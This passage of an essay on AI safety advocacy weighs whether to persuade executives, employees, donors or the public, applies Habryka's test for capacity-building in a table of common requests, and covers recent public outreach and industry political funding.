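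Wentworth was debating Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote "AI 2027" and thought it was also useful to persuade ordinary employees. Larsen imagined a junior engineer at OpenAI who notices during training that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and warns the company's leaders. He argued that advocates can't know in advance which decisions will matter, so they should try to make the whole company think more clearly. Wentworth answered that incentives determine what large organisations do, whatever individual employees want. The 2026 letter on pacing AI gives Larsen's view some support, since more than a thousand employees signed it, but the largest delays that year followed decisions by executives and officials.

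Wentworth's advice would have improved a lot of early outreach to the wealthy, which often aimed only to worry powerful people. But it doesn't remove the risk of speeding up AI, since Musk did what the Future of Life Institute asked and still co-founded OpenAI.

Habryka's test covers more of that risk. He asks whether a programme mostly moves people into positions that give them incentives to build more powerful AI or become "personally more powerful", or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. He offered this as a rough summary of how he judges capacity-building, and admitted he had no one-sentence rule. The test is easy to apply to a rich listener who founds a company, and harder to apply to Aschenbrenner. A fund manager loses money when his forecasts are wrong, which encourages accuracy, but he also gains when other people believe the forecasts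 and buy the shares he already owns.

The table applies both ideas to some common requests. The ratings are rough judgements, and Habryka hasn't endorsed them.

| Request | Who can say yes | What they gain by building AI | Habryka's test | Likely effect on AI's pace now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or fund a new AI company | Billionaires, senior researchers | Profit, fame and control | Fails | Small, unless they bring tens of billions of dollars |
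| Buy shares in a leading AI company | Investors | Profit | Mostly fails | Very small while others want the shares |
| Start a national AI project | Heads of government | Military and economic power | Fails | Possibly a large speedup |
| Pay for independent testing or public explanation | Donors | Little, unless they own AI shares | Passes | Very small |
| Delay a model or keep a method secret | A few executives | A lead over rivals | Unclear, as they already build AI | Some slowing, if rivals don't catch up |
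| Pass a law that binds every developer | Legislators | Little personally | Passes | Possibly a large slowdown |

Advocates can put a request in the wrong category. *Ways to buy time*, written before FTX collapsed, lists ideas for slowing AI down. It recommends events that bring safety researchers and AGI developers together, and cites the Singularity Summits as an earlier example. It warns that such events could produce insights that speed AI up, but the 2010 Summit posed a different danger because it gave DeepMind an introduction to Thiel.

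The general public, in the bottom row of the table, has the least to gain from building AI, and the movement neglected it for years. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who long treated persuading the public as a distraction, have turned to public outreach and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Voters can't respond to a warning about AI by starting an AI company. But the policy commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would drop the risk of extinction in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as opposition to data centres. Campaigners for a law may also still need rich donors, because wealthy people support the other side too. Leading the Future, a political group supported by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million.
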